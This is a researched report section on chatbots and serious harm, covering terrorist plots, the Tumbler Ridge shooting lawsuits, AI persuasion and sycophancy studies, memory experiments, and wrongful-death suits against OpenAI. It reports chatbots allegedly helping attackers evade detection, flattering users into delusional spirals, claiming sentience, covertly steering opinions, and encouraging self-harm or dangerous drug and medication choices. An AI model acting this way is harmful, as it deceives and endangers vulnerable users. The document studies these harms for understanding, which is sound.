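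Trained scientists are a more serious concern because they already have the practical skills that novices lack. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The scientists may not have intended harm, since research on defending against a disease often requires the same knowledge.

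### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

The known attacks and plots involve conventional methods, and there is much better evidence that the attackers used chatbots than that the chatbots helped them. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. In one of them, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI in the planning but have released few details.

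The most detailed public record concerns the shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia on 10 February 2026, one of the worst school shootings in Canada's history. A lawsuit filing quotes the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that, in those conversations, the chatbot helped her evade detection. According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, the amended lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT helped her make a gun part and wrote elaborate mass-shooting scenarios.

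The logs are direct evidence of what the chatbot wrote, although the people suing OpenAI chose which parts to quote. No court has decided whether the attack would have failed without the chatbot. A shooting needs far less expertise than a biological weapon, so technical instructions probably add less. Advice on avoiding detection could matter more, because it lowers the chance that somebody notices and intervenes before anyone is hurt.

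According to McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism found that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. If that is right, the group looked for help, but it may already have had the knowledge or been able to find it elsewhere.

Militants in Nigeria have given the fullest account of how they used chatbots. Ingram's *The handler was the app* reports that the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. They described specialised units and internal training for using AI, and ADF Magazine quotes one saying "We used it a lot". Juelich concluded that the groups used AI to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons.

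In one case, a commander asked a chatbot how fighters could jump over the trenches around a military base on motorcycles. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Ingram says the group then captured the base. Of all these cases, this one most clearly suggests that a chatbot's advice changed the result, though the deaths show that the fighters still had to learn much of the jump through practice. The account also relies on the memories of former members, who may not know what else contributed to the victory. Juelich described Boko Haram's use of AI as still conventional, but some former members said the group had previously considered weapons capable of mass casualties.

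Researchers can't randomly assign real attackers to use or not use a chatbot, so investigators have to reconstruct what each attacker would have done without the advice. Counting plots that involved chatbots can't show this, because as chatbots replace search engines, more attackers will consult them even if the advice adds nothing. Better evidence would be a case in which an attacker failed at a particular step, asked a chatbot about it, and then succeeded. Investigators can look for that sequence only if someone has kept the conversation.

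Those records could also help people stop an attack. According to court filings described in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026), people inside OpenAI raised warnings before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the company did not alert the authorities. If a service deleted every conversation when it ended, its staff would have no records to review when deciding whether to call the police.

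## Can conversation alone lead a person to serious harm?

Attackers bring a harmful goal to a chatbot, but most users don't want to hurt anyone. A conversation can lead these users to serious harm only by changing what they believe or are willing to do. When the person at risk is the user, little else has to happen. A woman who becomes convinced she no longer needs a medicine can simply stop taking it, and there may be nobody around to object. The last two links in the chain from an answer to an injury then hold almost automatically, so the danger depends mostly on whether a chatbot can change the user's mind.

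### How far one conversation can move someone

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about a non-political topic.

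The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points towards the proposal, relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further. Among people who had first opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

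The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. People also had almost no idea when a persuader's claims were false. A chatbot that gives many plausible but false reasons for a dangerous decision could therefore be as convincing as if its reasons were true.

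In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from talking to professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for that charity for years.

Giving away 21 pence of money one has just received is very far from a dangerous act, since it costs almost nothing and most people would approve of it. Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could talk someone into risking their life, so they have to guess from results like these. If people acted once their willingness to take some risk reached 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, a push of 13 points would tip someone already at 80 but not someone at 20. Average effects in paid volunteers are little help in estimating how many people are that close to a dangerous decision.

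### Whether the system has to keep trying

A chatbot's secret campaign over several weeks changed people's views much less than one open argument did, at least on a political question. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against each user's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

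| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of people taking the chatbot's side | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Range of true values that fit the results | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the argument in a conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The hidden campaign failed partly because most people rarely talk to a chatbot about anything related to a basic income. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, and 40% of the people in this group never encountered the argument. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing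 to keep using it.

These results weaken the idea that a chatbot needs persistence to be persuasive. A single open conversation moved people by 21 points, and a stateless system can hold such a conversation. A stateless system could also have run the hidden campaign, since the instruction was the same in every session, but that campaign had very little effect. Lack of memory is therefore poor protection against a chatbot that argues openly, while the subtler steering that people often fear appears weak with or without memory. However, the experiment covered only one topic, and the researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained.

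An AI's persistence matters more for making a change of mind last than for causing it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Anyone trying to swing an election would therefore have to renew the effect or time it carefully. But someone in distress may act on a conversation the same evening, before the effect has faded.

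### How agreement strengthens a false belief

In the persuasion experiments, the chatbot argued for a position. A chatbot can also strengthen a belief by agreeing with what the user already suspects. Researchers call this sycophancy, and training on human ratings encourages it.

Suppose a man thinks there is a small chance that his doctor is hiding something from him. He puts the odds at 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%. The correct way to update on a reply is

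new odds = old odds × P(this reply if the belief is true) / P(this reply if the belief is false)

A man tells a chatbot about his suspicion, the chatbot agrees that it sounds reasonable, and he treats this as doubling the odds that he is right. He then mentions another detail, and the chatbot agrees again.

| Agreeable replies so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 to 10 | 17% |
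| 2 | 4 to 10 | 29% |
| 3 | 8 to 10 | 44% |
| 4 | 16 to 10 | 62% |
| 5 | 32 to 10 | 76% |

If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the doctor was hiding something, the two probabilities in the formula are equal, so its replies are not evidence and his estimate should stay at 9%. If it agrees with 90% of true suspicions and 80% of false ones, each reply should multiply the odds by only 1.125, and five replies should raise his estimate to about 15%. His mistake is to treat the chatbot's agreement as an independent opinion when it mostly repeats his own.

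He could discover this by opening a new session and telling the chatbot that he trusts his doctor completely. If it agrees with that too, he has very little reason to rely on its agreement. The test works best on a stateless system, because a memory feature could reveal which answer he hoped for.

Careful reasoning is not a complete defence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates her beliefs by the correct rule every time. She starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are. Each round goes as follows:

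1. She voices an opinion. The more confident she is in a belief, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. If it is being impartial, it reports one of them at random. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
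4. She updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence changes the user's odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, twelve more pieces for the false belief than against it make her more than 99% confident. The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the false belief. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, she became that sure half the time, depending mainly on which opinion she happened to voice first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies made this outcome more common.

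The simulated chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything. It chooses each reply using only her latest message and the evidence in that round, so the 100 rounds could be 100 separate sessions with a stateless system. The process continues because her own belief carries over from one round to the next.

Two remedies reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. When the researchers prevented the chatbot from making things up, it could still mislead the user by choosing which true facts to mention. When the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, she was misled much less often. Her risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot if up to about half of the replies were sycophantic, and it began to fall once the flattery was frequent enough for her to notice. Some risk remained even when the remedies were combined, because a biased selection of true facts is hard to recognise.

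The simulation shows that a spiral can happen, but not how often real people fall into one. The imaginary user learns about vaccines only from the chatbot, whereas most people also have relatives, doctors and newspapers. The simulation therefore better describes someone who has stopped talking to other people. A chatbot that encourages this isolation removes one of the main things that could end the spiral.

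### Conversations with people who became delusional

Similar spirals seem to happen outside simulations too. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines the complete chat records of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The researchers used a language model to label the 391,562 messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. They often rephrased something the user had said and said it was very important. In 18 of the 19 records, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs, and died by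 suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers checked the most serious messages by hand and found 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only about 17% of those cases. The study gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and a third.

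It is harder to tell whether the chatbots caused the delusions or only endorsed them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's records to estimate how much each message changed the odds that later ones would endorse a delusion. A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the records much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer.

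The largest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which on average was equivalent to roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. This is good evidence for ending sessions sooner, because a stateless system starts the next session without those messages. But statelessness alone shouldn't reassure us, since a single session can run for hours. Some of the 19 users also had elaborate rituals for carrying "their" chatbot into new sessions, as people did with the personas they copied.

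These records can't show how common such spirals are, because they come from people who believed a chatbot had harmed them. The analysis infers influence from the order of the messages, but someone whose illness was getting worse might have written increasingly delusional messages to any listener. When the researchers knew which model a person was talking to, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

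### The same models with and without memory

Experiments that switch memory on and off give a more direct answer about what a stateless system avoids. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote artificial conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a multiple-choice question on the same subject. They counted how often a model that could answer correctly on its own switched to the answer that matched the user's mistake. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were as follows:

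| What the model received with the question | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from one of three memory systems | 18.1% to 41.2% | 2.6% to 3.7% |

The notes did more damage than the full conversation because the memory systems tended to store what the user believed and leave out the chatbot's correction. When the user had accepted the correction, the notes usually reflected that, and the rate for the worst system fell from about 42% to 7%. Better note-taking could therefore remove much of the problem. For now, a user with a false belief may be better off in one continuous session than with a product that stores a summary of the conversation.

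Other tests also link memory to sycophancy, with exceptions. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memory, found more deferential wording when memory was on. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), stored user profiles increased agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it compiled them poorly. Plenty of sycophancy also remains when memory is off. *PersistBench* (2026) compared five models and found that answers without memory still failed the test about 30% of the time. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the model that graded the answers had access to the user's stored beliefs and may have misclassified coincidental agreement as flattery.

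*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured a chatbot's effect on people, while the tests above all measure what the chatbot writes. In the study, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile of each participant based on a questionnaire, and a third group's started fresh every day.

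People felt closer to the chatbot over the days, and the feeling grew just as fast when the chatbot had no memory. In a final task, the groups were also equally likely to accept impossible suggestions from the AI, although people whose chatbot had memory may have accepted a few more plausible ones. They also gradually revealed more about themselves. More worryingly, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, whether or not their chatbot had memory. The study had no group without a chatbot, so something else could have caused this.

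A five-day trial with paid volunteers can't reproduce months of dependence in someone who is ill, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to avoid escalating emotions. Still, the trial suggests that attachment depends at least as much on the user's memory as on the chatbot's, since a person who returns every evening remembers the earlier conversations even if the chatbot doesn't.

### Lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns

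The most detailed recent allegations concern Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with severe epilepsy. In 2025 she sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The newspaper reports that the chatbot helped her cut her daily dose of lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures, from 400 milligrams towards zero, and that it offered reassurance about warning signs. According to doctors, reducing the drug in this way was dangerous because it could bring on seizures. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents' lawsuit against OpenAI became public in October 2026.

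EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that reducing the drug contributed to her death. People with epilepsy can also die suddenly while taking their medicine. If the allegations are right, though, this is delegated planning with a fatal result. The chatbot would not have needed memory, because she could have reported her current dose in each session.

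Sam Nelson, 19, died of an overdose in May 2025 after combining Xanax, alcohol and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).

Several families blame ChatGPT for a relative's suicide. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that it advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). In October 2026, the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleged that three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT had convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found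 no family or emotional cause for his death.

The same organisation represents Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say ChatGPT made them psychotic and who are now recovering. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a similar suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A suit over a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, was the first to connect a chatbot to a homicide, according to Fortune (2025).

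None of these cases is clear evidence about a stateless system. ChatGPT offered some form of product memory by the time of each death, so a case would be clear evidence only if someone showed that the user had turned memory off. In the Nelson case, the parents allege that ChatGPT built on earlier conversations (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*). That could mean stored memory, or one long conversation that Nelson kept returning to, which a stateless system could also have provided.

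Even so, some of the alleged advice, such as a recommendation to take Xanax with kratom, would have been dangerous in a single session with no memory of earlier ones. Months of conversation about the meaning of life are more likely to depend on continuity between sessions, although a teenager can provide much of it himself by returning to the subject every night.

The suits are also weak evidence of how often chatbots cause deaths. Lawyers choose cases with striking messages, and people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a doctor have no reason to sue. But the suits can bring complete conversations into court, where both sides can examine them.

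### Whether the user's own act breaks the chain

A company sued over such a death can argue that the user, not the chatbot, caused it. This resembles Karnofsky's reason for trusting a tool, that a person decides whether to act on its answer. Under American law, a family suing for negligence usually has to prove that the death would not have happened without the company's conduct, and that the connection between them was close enough to hold the company responsible. A later act by somebody else can break that connection if it was sufficiently independent or unexpected.

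Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that relieves others of liability, because the person chose it. Two common exceptions are when the defendant's conduct produced a mental state in which the person couldn't resist the impulse, and when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a psychiatric hospital does. Some allegations against OpenAI seem to fit the first exception. Adam Raine's parents, for instance, say that ChatGPT systematically isolated their son from the people he loved, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

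No court appears to have made a final ruling on this defence in a chatbot case. The closest is a preliminary ruling in an earlier suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Bloomberg Government reports that the judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the chatbot's output. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. So a suicide doesn't automatically end such a case, but the judge didn't establish that the chatbot caused the death. A California court is now coordinating many of the suits against OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law expects its three new cases to join them.

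The defence is weaker when the user never meant to come to harm. Nelson allegedly took a drug to relieve nausea, and Wan allegedly followed advice about reducing her dose. A user's act is hardly unexpected when the chatbot recommended it. OpenAI could still argue that the users were careless to rely on a chatbot, but in California that normally reduces the damages instead of defeating the claim. If a jury put the loss at $1 million and held the user 40% responsible, the company would owe $600,000. Wan's parents also have to show that she would probably have lived if she had kept taking the drug, and that medical question may be the harder one in their case.
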